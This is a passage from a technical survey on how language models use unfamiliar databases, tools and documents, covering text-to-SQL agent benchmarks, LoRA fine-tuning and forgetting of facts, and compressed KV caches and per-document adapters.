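| Schema and one retrieved document | 42.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 |
| The seven tools | 54.6 | 76.6 | 86.6 |
| Files and a command line | 47.1 | 77.7 | 88.8 |

In the first two rows, the model writes a single query, with one retry if the database returns an error. In the last two, it can explore for as long as it needs. Adding one document raises the score by 9 to 17 points and uses at most 1,500 tokens, the fewest of any improvement. The seven tools add another 12 to 20 points. With them, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about ten calls per task, and its input was 1.8 times as long as with the schema alone.

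The agents' gain over one retrieved document comes partly from reading more documents and partly from computing and testing. A third of the tasks that depended on documents needed facts from two or more, and the retriever supplied only one. On the music-store data, where the rules are spread across several memos, Opus went from 42.9% with one document to 78.6% with the tools and 94.0% with files. A fifth condition, with several retrieved documents but no exploratory queries, would show how much of the gain comes from each.

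The documents were also unusually helpful. In 91% of cases, the fact needed for a task specified the exact table, column or code to use, and 93% of the documents contained pieces of SQL. The agent that Liao and colleagues tested on real business questions scored 21.4% at best. It ran on an older model, so its score is not directly comparable with the 87%, but 87% is not a reasonable expectation with an ordinary company's documentation.

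On older public tests, agents have improved quickly. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* has databases that often contain more than 1,000 columns, and its Snow version has 547 questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 2.2% with DAIL-SQL, which writes the query from a prompt without exploring the database, and 13.0% as an agent. The best score rose from 23.8% at the benchmark's release to 96.7% by September 2026, according to *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026). On BIRD, another widely used test, the best system scored 82.4% and people scored 93.0%.

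The answer keys behind these scores contain many mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. One of those queries asks for the weather near a point but swaps the latitude and longitude, so it runs without an error and returns results for the wrong place. To find such mistakes, an agent tested each reference answer by running its own queries against the database, and SQL experts then reviewed the answers it flagged. On the BIRD subset, the experts confirmed 83% of its reports.

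When the researchers corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents, the agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. XLANG Lab revised its Spider 2.0 answers after the audit, so the 96.7% may have been scored against a more accurate answer key. The score still can't show whether the best agents understand unfamiliar databases or have adapted to the peculiarities of this benchmark.

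Good documentation explains part of the progress. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow with a *semantic layer*, a curated description that connects business terms to tables and columns. The model writes a short request in those terms, which ordinary software translates into SQL. Someone has to prepare the layer for each new company, but doesn't have to train the model. Fine-tuning also takes preparation. *ProSPy* (2026) lists the expense of writing example queries, the differences between versions of SQL, and the difficulty of covering each company's own kinds of analysis.

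Without such a description, the model has to infer meanings from the data. *APEX-SQL* (2026) deals with databases that have uninformative column names. Its agent first states what the question requires without naming any columns, then queries stored values to find columns that fit. The agent scored 53.0% on Spider 2.0-Snow.

### Unfamiliar tools and code

A tool can itself be the new target. A company might connect a model to an internal booking service that is absent from its training data, so the model knows the service only from its description. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose correctly among five candidate tools or answer without one. Some of the tools were deliberately weak, such as a restaurant search that leaves out the type of cuisine when the user has asked for it. GPT-4o chose correctly 75.87% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B without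 further training did so 40.52% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of tool use raised Llama's accuracy only to 48.09% and cut that of another small model, Mistral 7B, from 45.33% to 18.28%. He and colleagues attribute such failures to models learning which tools were common in training instead of comparing descriptions. They therefore built training examples in which the same question appears first with no suitable tool, then with a weak one, then with a better one, and had the model rank the tools before choosing. Llama reached 90.15% and Mistral 80.28%. The test questions came from the same process as the training data, which gave these models an advantage over GPT-4o, and some of the test tools had appeared in training. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning of the same underlying model is more informative, and it shows that training on other tools can teach a model either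 to read descriptions or to ignore them.

*ToLeaP* (2025) likewise found that models did not transfer their experience with known tools to new ones, and attributed this to shortcut learning. A description may also be too general to help. Hao, Jin and colleagues, in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, found that knowledge from specific instances of tool use gave strong and reliable gains, while abstract statements of intent gave little. The descriptions of a large collection of tools may not fit in the prompt, so many systems retrieve the relevant ones first. Another option is to train the model to remember the tools, but *TInR* (2026) notes that some earlier attempts covered only small sets.

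An unfamiliar code repository combines the problems of documents and tools. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) describes the usual approach as RAG over the whole codebase. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) found that the code around the gap to be filled and the project functions that the new code might call were especially useful to retrieve.

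A model can also run code, which makes some guesses easy to test. Suppose a library has renamed a function since the model's training data ended. The model writes the old name from memory, and the program stops with an error. The model can then open the installed version of the library, find the new name and try again. The installed code is the version the program uses, whereas a retrieved page of documentation might describe a different one. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats work on repositories as a cycle of retrieving, writing and interacting with the environment, rather than one retrieval followed by one answer.

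Running code may not reveal that the library has kept a function's name but changed the function's behaviour, because the program can run normally and still produce wrong results. A test written for the original behaviour would expose the change, but only if the repository has one.

### Where the loop goes wrong

Mistakes can accumulate because each tool call depends on the results of earlier ones. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of an uncorrected error, only about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰) would finish without one. Real errors aren't independent and many get corrected, but long tasks are still less reliable. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-397B eight times on each of 380 tasks that need both a database and the web. The model solved 58.95% of the tasks at least once, but its average success rate across all tasks was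 32.80%, so it succeeded in only about 56% of its runs on the tasks it was able to solve.

Some errors occur because agents stop searching too soon. In one task on the music-store data, agents correctly removed test accounts from the sales figures but missed the requirement, in a second document, to exclude a six-hour outage as well. Old documentation adds to the difficulty. In 64% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues generated, the documents or the glossary still contained an outdated version of a fact the agent needed.

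Other wrong answers come from a table that looks right. One question was how many members of a coffee chain's loyalty scheme were at the Bronze level on 21 August. The company reassigned members' levels on 26 August and overwrote the old ones in the main table. A history table kept the earlier levels and gave the correct count of 826. Opus used the main table in all twelve of its runs and answered 880. In two of those runs, the history table's name appeared in a tool result, but the model never queried that table. A query on either table runs without an error, so the model would have had to allow for the possibility that the main table had changed, with no error message to prompt it.

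A low score can also exaggerate such failures. When Opus worked with files and a command line, 56% of its failed runs contained the right numbers but in a different format from the reference answer, such as with names instead of identification codes. Counting those runs as correct raises its accuracy from 88.8% to 94%.

Harder tasks leave much more room for improvement. Tomitsuka and colleagues simulated a New York food-delivery company whose database had 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and tested 14 models on 210 tasks such as banning fraudulent accounts, setting courier bonuses and forecasting costs. The models could query all the tables and use Python libraries for statistics and machine learning, though 99 of the tasks hid the data after a certain month. The main test used a private version of the company, so no model could have memorised its data. The best model, again Claude Opus 5.5,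 scored at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the tasks and averaged 59.5. Nine of the 14 models averaged below 35.

The researchers wrote a working solution for every task using only the data available to the agent, so missing information can't explain these scores. Models often analysed the wrong quantity or optimised for the wrong goal. In one task the agent has data up to the end of April and must forecast a figure for May. The reference solution reads six of the 235 tables, works out the minimum-pay rule behind the figure and scores 94. An agent that repeats April's $1.44 million misses by $1.41 million and scores −1.

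## What does fine-tuning on the target store in the weights?

After fine-tuning on the target, the model can answer from its weights without a lookup. How well this works often depends more on the training text than on how many weights the developer trains. Learning new facts can also damage the model's knowledge of old ones.

### The LoRA update

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

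W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The developer chooses the *rank* r and a constant α that scales the update. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. At rank 16, A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before.

BA is a sum of r products, each a column times a row, while the ΔW derived earlier for a document in the prompt is a single such product. Unlike ΔW, BA is the same for every token and applies as long as the module is attached.

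*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) counts about 3N² multiplications per token for full fine-tuning of an N-by-N matrix W: N² to compute the layer's output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the changes to W. LoRA replaces the last N² with 6Nr for A and B, so at N = 4,096 and r = 16 it takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, also tested whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. It trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank LoRA reduced the prediction error as fast as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank LoRA matched that rate at first and then slowed, sooner at lower ranks.

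LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when its module had more capacity than the data required and covered all layers, especially the *feed-forward* ones, which process each token separately after attention has combined information from different tokens. A module with 250 million parameters in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward layers. LoRA also worked best at about ten times the learning rate (the size of each training step) that suited full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.

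These tests measured how well a model predicts instructions and worked solutions. Storing arbitrary new facts is a different task and depends heavily on the training data.

### Training on the text or on the answers it supports

The simplest approach is to continue pretraining on the document itself. If d₁, d₂, … are the document's tokens, training minimises

L(θ′) = −Σ log p(d_t | d_<t; θ′),

where d_<t stands for all the tokens before d_t. The loss is low when the model gives each actual next token a high probability. It counts the wording of a finance memo as much as the rule the memo contains.

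*Distillation* trains on the answers that the document makes possible. The "teacher" is the original model with the document c in its prompt, and the "student" is a copy with trainable weights and no document. For a question x and an answer y, training minimises

L(θ′) = Σ KL( p(· | c, x, y_<t; θ) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t; θ′) ),

summed over the tokens of the answer and averaged over many questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

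KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)),

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

Suppose a memo says the fiscal year starts in February. With the memo in its prompt, the teacher gives "February" a probability of 0.9 and "January" 0.1. Without the memo, the student gives "February" 0.2 and "January" 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15, and training reduces it by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

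The student therefore learns how strongly the memo supports each answer, but it also copies the teacher's mistakes. The method needs questions that cover the document, usually written by a model, and the teacher has to process the document during training. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more resource-intensive version that also matches the two models' internal vectors in every layer. In the paper's long-document tests, neither that version nor ordinary LoRA training was consistently better.

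### Why one statement of a fact is rarely enough

A model can memorise a document and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. They trained small models from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people. The models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the other half. Models trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, correctly answered 96.6%.

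To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, such as the one about the person's degree. A question contains only the person's name, so it lacked those cues. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right from the first point tested, before any of the six facts had appeared in the text.

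Five reworded biographies per person, with the sentences in the same order, raised accuracy to 41%, while putting the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%. These models had been trained only on biographies, so a model pretrained on ordinary text may need less repetition. In the same paper, adding varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one, which is some evidence for this.

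*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tested a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the Active Reading method, a model proposes ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. The model then writes a new text for each way, and these texts become the training data. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly about obscure facts from Wikipedia and about companies' financial filings. Each method of generating text produced about 4 billion words.

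| Training or prompt | Wikipedia facts | Filings: finding information | Filings: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no document | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| No training, right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

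On the Wikipedia facts, Active Reading did almost as well as having the right document in the prompt. That is a modest standard because the model in the last row had no instruction training. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% correctly from the same documents. On the filings, having the document in the prompt worked much better than Active Reading, particularly on questions that required reasoning about the figures.

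Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's success to variety, since its texts shared fewer phrases with one another. Better coverage can't explain the result, because the generated questions and answers covered the test answers slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did. Even after training on varied texts, a model that has learned who runs a department may still fail to name the department that this person runs.

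It also takes a lot of text. The Wikipedia articles in the test made up about 0.1% of the encyclopedia, so 4 billion words comes to more than half a million per article. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. It recovered after they raised the learning rate and mixed in a lot of ordinary pretraining text, though they could not say why the extra text helped. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the weaker models answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year, so it had learned his connection to the award but not the date.

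Variety helps on a much smaller scale as well. For a test called PaperQA, Back and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA modules on the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers. GPT-4.1 then graded answers to 450 questions from 0 to 10. The training data came in several forms, with these average scores:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.19 | 4.59 |
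| 40 question-answer pairs per paper | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Original text, summaries, rewrites and question-answer pairs | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Every run had the same number of training steps, so the gains came from the content of the data, not from longer training. Some of the advantage of question-answer pairs probably comes from practising the test format, which also complicated the results on the 2024 news events.

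It is less clear which model should write the training data. Back and colleagues got better results from questions written by GPT-4.1 than from those written by Llama-3.1-8B. But in the Active Reading experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.3% after training on its own texts and 62.3% after training on texts written by the 70-billion-parameter version. Using a stronger model to write the data may matter more when the training set is small, because each wrong or missing answer then affects a larger share of it.

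### How much a LoRA module can hold

Back and colleagues measured capacity using facts that a model could not have learned already. These were a phone book of invented people and a set of altered facts, such as "Paris is in Italy", which the module has to learn in place of what the model learned earlier. They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of material from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

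Modules of higher rank stored more, but capacity grew more slowly than the number of parameters. At any given rank, accuracy fell sharply once the material passed a certain size. To compare modules, the researchers divided the largest amount of material each could learn above a set accuracy by its number of trained parameters. This ratio was highest at low ranks, typically around rank 4.

The measured limits are far below what the parameter count would suggest. The estimate above of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. A 20,000-token phone book has at most about 1,000 entries, and a ten-digit number contains 33 bits, so the whole book contains at most about 33,000 bits. A rank-2 module for Llama-3.1-8B has about 6 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could store more than 300 such phone books, yet the low-rank modules began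 to fail on phone books of up to 20,000 tokens.

The training schedule may explain much of the gap. Each module trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples regardless of the phone book's length, so numbers in longer books were repeated less. The 2-bit estimate applies to very long training. The scoring was also strict, because a single wrong digit made an answer wrong. A model that got each digit right 95% of the time would get only about 60% of ten-digit numbers right. The results therefore show how much a module can learn in a fixed amount of training, which is relevant to a developer with a limited budget, rather than a hard limit on storage.

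Small modules are efficient, so one option is to use several. Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 modules and compared them with one rank-32 module of the same total size. The phone book exceeded the large module's capacity, while the small modules remained accurate. But each small module apparently got its own 1,500 training steps, which would mean eight times as much training per phone number. The experimenters also always selected the right module. When an embedding search selected the module on PaperQA, accuracy could fall below that of a single module trained on all the papers.

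### Do new facts cause false answers?

Fine-tuning can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, which researchers call a form of *hallucination*. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training on new facts causes this. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question repeatedly with ten different prompts and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

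The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on the test fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model had learned to answer, each as a share of all training examples. The damage was greatest when all training facts were unknown. Accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known was 55.8% after 50 passes through the data, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

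Stopping early works for teaching a model a style or an answer format, but not for teaching it a new database, because by then it has learned few of the new facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not drop when the training data contained only known facts, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss.

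The effect of new facts depends on how they are spread across kinds of fact, as well as on their overall proportion. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people with four kinds of fact, such as birth year and university. When every fact of one kind was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and it also fell on the other kinds and on real Wikipedia facts. Even a small amount of new material did serious damage if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same kind. A company's internal codes could easily be such a case. Adding a small number of known facts late in training repaired much of the damage.

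### What causes forgetting

Training on questions that the model cannot answer may teach it to guess, the model may run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

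The model learned both sets completely. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with random identifiers it never fell by more than 4. Guessing or a shortage of room should have done similar damage in both cases. The researchers also tried names with one or two parts replaced by random characters. With 10,000 places of each type, forgetting increased steadily with the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and for real cities:

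| Type of name | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simplified model of memory shows why similarity matters. Suppose a matrix W links a vector k for each place to a vector u for its country. One training step on a new place j adds

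ΔW = η(u_j − ū)k_jᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old place h, the output then changes by

ΔW k_h = η(u_j − ū)(k_j · k_h).

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two places' vectors are. Enough of these pushes can make Greece score higher than Italy for Milan. Real networks spread facts over many layers, so the equation predicts which names cause more forgetting but not how many points are lost.

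*RL's Razor* (2025) compares forgetting under ordinary fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model, measured by the KL divergence. The correlation was very strong, with an R² of 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it tends to find solutions close to the original model. The paper leaves open why a larger change does more damage.

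Interference between similar facts is a plausible answer, though it also suggests the rule is incomplete. The model learned the realistic names and the random identifiers equally well, so its answers on the new task presumably changed by similar amounts. But it forgot far more in one case than in the other.

Dang and colleagues also found that after learning new facts, their models paid less attention to the name in a question and more to the surrounding words, and that errors spread most to questions with similar wording. This shift in attention may be a result of the interference rather than its cause. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot as much as under full fine-tuning, even though its attention weights had not changed. Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

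Keeping the model's outputs from drifting worked better. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a frozen copy. During the rest of the training, they penalized the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the copy's. Neither version has a document in its prompt here, and the frozen copy serves only to preserve old knowledge. The drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, while accuracy on the new facts stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

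Penalties on changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, and so did LoRA. LoRA left accuracy on familiar facts between 78% and 84% at every rank tested, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning and 91% with the penalty on outputs. This seems to conflict with *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which bases the conclusion in its title on models trained on programming and mathematics. The two results are consistent if LoRA forgets less mainly when it also learns less. A module that learns thousands of new facts still changes the model's answers about similar old ones, however few parameters it has.

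## Can a document be prepared once instead of being read at every query?

When a 60,000-token contract is in the prompt, the model computes keys and values for every token before it starts to answer. If the server discards them, the model repeats this work for the next question. Several methods instead process the document once and save the result as a shortened KV cache or a small LoRA module. The server loads this alongside the unchanged model when a question about that document arrives.

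### Training a short cache

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train the cache itself. A Cartridge has the same format as an ordinary KV cache, but for a document of n tokens it has p entries per layer, where p is much smaller than n. Gradient descent adjusts the keys and values while the model's weights stay frozen, so the entries stop corresponding to particular words.

Training begins from the real cache of the document's first p tokens. On LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records, this gave 55.3% accuracy, compared with 29.9% when training began from random numbers. A cache trained to predict the document's own words memorised them almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then did badly on other kinds of question. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model write questions and answers about chunks of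 the document, and trained the cache on them with the distillation objective described above.

Each training example needs only one chunk of the document, so the whole document can be longer than the context window. In one test, a Llama model with a 128,000-token window used a 484,000-token textbook to translate from Kalamang, a language with little written material. A cache trained on the whole book beat a prompt containing the book's first 130,000 tokens by 11 points on chrF, a translation score based on matching runs of characters. The cache did about as well as a prompt with a 60,000-token selection that people had made for the task.

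Across their tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues matched the quality of a full prompt with 38.6 times less memory, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The possible compression varied from about tenfold on the patient records to 100-fold on research papers.

They also joined pairs of separately trained caches, each for one company's annual report, and the model could answer questions that needed both. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) found that this failed with 20 separately trained caches, one for each patient. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cache loaded but 26.0% with all 20, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When they loaded other patients' caches as distractors in a quarter of the training examples, accuracy with all 20 rose to 77.8%.

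When there are hundreds of documents, a search can choose which caches to load. On the patient records, this method matched the best ordinary RAG score of 75.4% while loading 2,673 cache entries instead of 9,860 tokens of text. Earnings reports full of tables were harder to compress. Even with the right cache loaded, accuracy on them fell from 62.7% at twofold compression to 23.0% at 100-fold, while accuracy on technical-support notes hardly fell.

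### Calculating a short cache without training it

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the cache without gradient descent. In softmax attention, a block of cached tokens contributes two quantities for a query q, an average value and a *mass*, which is the sum of exp(q·k) over the block's keys k. The mass determines the block's weight relative to the rest of the prompt. A short cache that reproduces both quantities has the same effect as the full one.

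Suppose that for one query, three cached tokens have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1 and values of 10, 20 and 40. Their total score, or mass, is 10, and their weighted average value is (60 + 60 + 40)/10 = 16. If the question's own tokens have a mass of 10 and a value of 0, the attention output is (10 × 16 + 10 × 0)/20 = 8. Deleting the second and third cached tokens changes the output to 60/16 = 3.75. If the remaining cached token's score is then multiplied by 10/6 and its value is changed to 16, the output is 8 again.

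One entry can't match three for every possible query, so the method looks for the best compromise across a large sample of queries. It collects up to 50,000 per attention head, mostly by having the model repeat the document. In the simpler versions, it keeps the keys that receive the most attention, then fits each key's multiplier so that the masses match as closely as possible, and then fits the values. Both fits are least-squares problems, which standard software solves quickly. Some heads need more entries than others, so Zweiger and colleagues measure each head's needs once per model and divide the space accordingly. When they removed the method's components one at a time, removing this uneven division hurt the results most.

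On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B scored 44.4 with the full cache, 41.6 with 5% of it and 33.8 with 1%. With a written summary at the 5% setting, it scored 21.9. Adding up the stages, compressing a 60,000-token patient record for Gemma-3-12B on one H200 GPU takes about 15 seconds with the fastest version and about 12 minutes with the most thorough. Trained caches still did better on patient records at 100-fold compression. Zweiger and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent having more options, since it can create keys that were never in the original cache.

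### One adapter per document

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each document as a LoRA module. A model rewrites the document several times and writes questions and answers about it. The module is then trained on sequences that each combine a rewrite, a question and its answer. It changes only the feed-forward layers and usually takes up a few megabytes. When a question arrives, the system selects documents with an ordinary search, merges their modules into one update to the model, and answers without the documents' text in the prompt.

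The modules alone beat ordinary RAG on several question sets, and combining them with the text did better still. But as Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues point out, the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs that the model had presumably seen in pretraining. The modules may have worked partly by helping the model recall facts it had already learned.

The main weakness of modules is that they are hard to merge. Joining two caches end to end keeps all their entries, so attention can still favour the relevant document. Two modules B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, however, have to become a single change to the same weights. Adding them makes the total change too large, while averaging them halves the strength of each, and in both cases the irrelevant document affects every token. Back and colleagues ruled out search errors by merging the modules for exactly the documents that their questions came from, but the scores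 still fell steadily as the number of modules rose from one to five.

Storage is another problem for large collections. If each module took 5 MB, modules for the 21 million Wikipedia chunks in the original RAG system would need about 105 terabytes, while the text takes up roughly 13 gigabytes. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) raises the same objection, and *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that training a module for every document limits how far the method can scale.

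### Writing an adapter in one pass

A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's weights, can replace the separate training runs. An early version, DyPRAG, learned to reproduce modules that developers had already trained. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains the hypernetwork without such modules. It uses the distillation objective on many documents, and the student is the model with the generated module attached.

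To prepare a new document, the frozen model reads it once, producing a vector for every token at every layer. In each layer, the hypernetwork uses r learned queries, where r is the LoRA rank, to attend to these vectors. It turns each of the r results into one column of B and one row of A. For a long document, it does this chunk by chunk and stacks the resulting matrices, so two chunks give the update B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

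Separately trained modules fail when they are added together this way. When Back and colleagues combined modules by plain stacking, performance collapsed because the total change was too large. A hypernetwork can learn to generate modules that work when added. In one test, Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on texts split into as many as eight chunks.

That test hid a four-digit number in filler text. The hypernetwork had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens, but the model found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its context window. But storing one number is much easier than storing a report. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues report that this is similar to the result of shortening the text to 40% of its length. Writing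 the module took less than a second.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. With a module generated from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the module. This test measures recitation, and the model sees the correct preceding text at every step. As the experiments with invented biographies showed, a model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. The paper presents the system as a basis for further training on real tasks.

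### Moving a prompt into the weights

All of these methods leave the model's own weights unchanged. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), from Google, instead describes a model called Hope that transfers what it has recently read into its weights during periodic "sleep" phases. It uses on-policy self-distillation, meaning it trains on text it has generated itself. In an October 2026 Google Research post, *The sleep framework*, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni say the aim is to continuously add new facts while limiting catastrophic forgetting.

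Hope outperformed ordinary in-context learning in tests of answering questions and finding several items in long texts. It also beat DuoAttention, which keeps a full cache for only some of the attention heads. The paper attributes the gain to sleep. A memory that updates more slowly is more persistent but less able to adapt.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses the same metaphor for a more temporary process. Before old text leaves the cache, the model makes several extra passes to refine its *fast weights*, a small internal memory that changes as the model reads. More passes improved its reasoning about text it could no longer attend to, both on artificial tasks and on a mathematics test.

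### How much memory a document takes

The size of a KV cache follows from the model's design. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per vector. Each token therefore needs

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers.

At 16-bit precision, a number takes two bytes, so a token takes 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB. A cache of 6,000 entries should therefore take 844 MiB, which agrees with the 850 MiB that Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues report. Hardalov and colleagues give 141 MiB per thousand tokens, which also matches.

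Those 6,000 entries are a 20-fold compression of ten documents totaling 120,000 tokens. The full cache would take 17.7 GB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, and the model's weights take about 16 GB, which leaves room for seven full caches or about 140 compressed ones. A GPU produces more text per second when it serves many users at once, so the number of caches that fit in memory limits its total output. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the peak output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

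These caches are smaller than full ones but still much larger than the text they encode. A 12,000-token patient record compressed 20-fold takes 84 MiB, more than a thousand times the size of its plain text. A LoRA module of fixed rank is the same size for any document. Modules from Doc-to-LoRA grow with the number of chunks, but in the hidden-number test they used less than 50 MB of extra memory, compared with more than 12 GB for a 128,000-token prompt.

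### How much time preparation saves

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues at Amazon report that loading the ten compressed caches takes 30 to 50 milliseconds on H200 GPUs, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds to process the 120,000 tokens of text. The loading time implies a transfer rate of roughly 16 to 27 GiB per second, which is plausible if the caches are already in the server's main memory. Loading them from a disk could take much longer.

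The processing time is surprisingly short. Qwen3-8B multiplies and adds once for each of about 7 billion weights per token, so 120,000 tokens require about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting attention. A single H200 can do at most about 10¹⁵ per second, so the test presumably used several GPUs. Zweiger and colleagues measured 7 seconds on one H200 for half as many tokens, with a model about one and a half times as large. The Amazon figures may therefore greatly understate the saving in GPU time.

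Both Amazon papers also state that a tenfold reduction in tokens cuts the computation for processing a prompt about 100-fold. This is true only of attention. The cost of processing n tokens is roughly

an + bn²,

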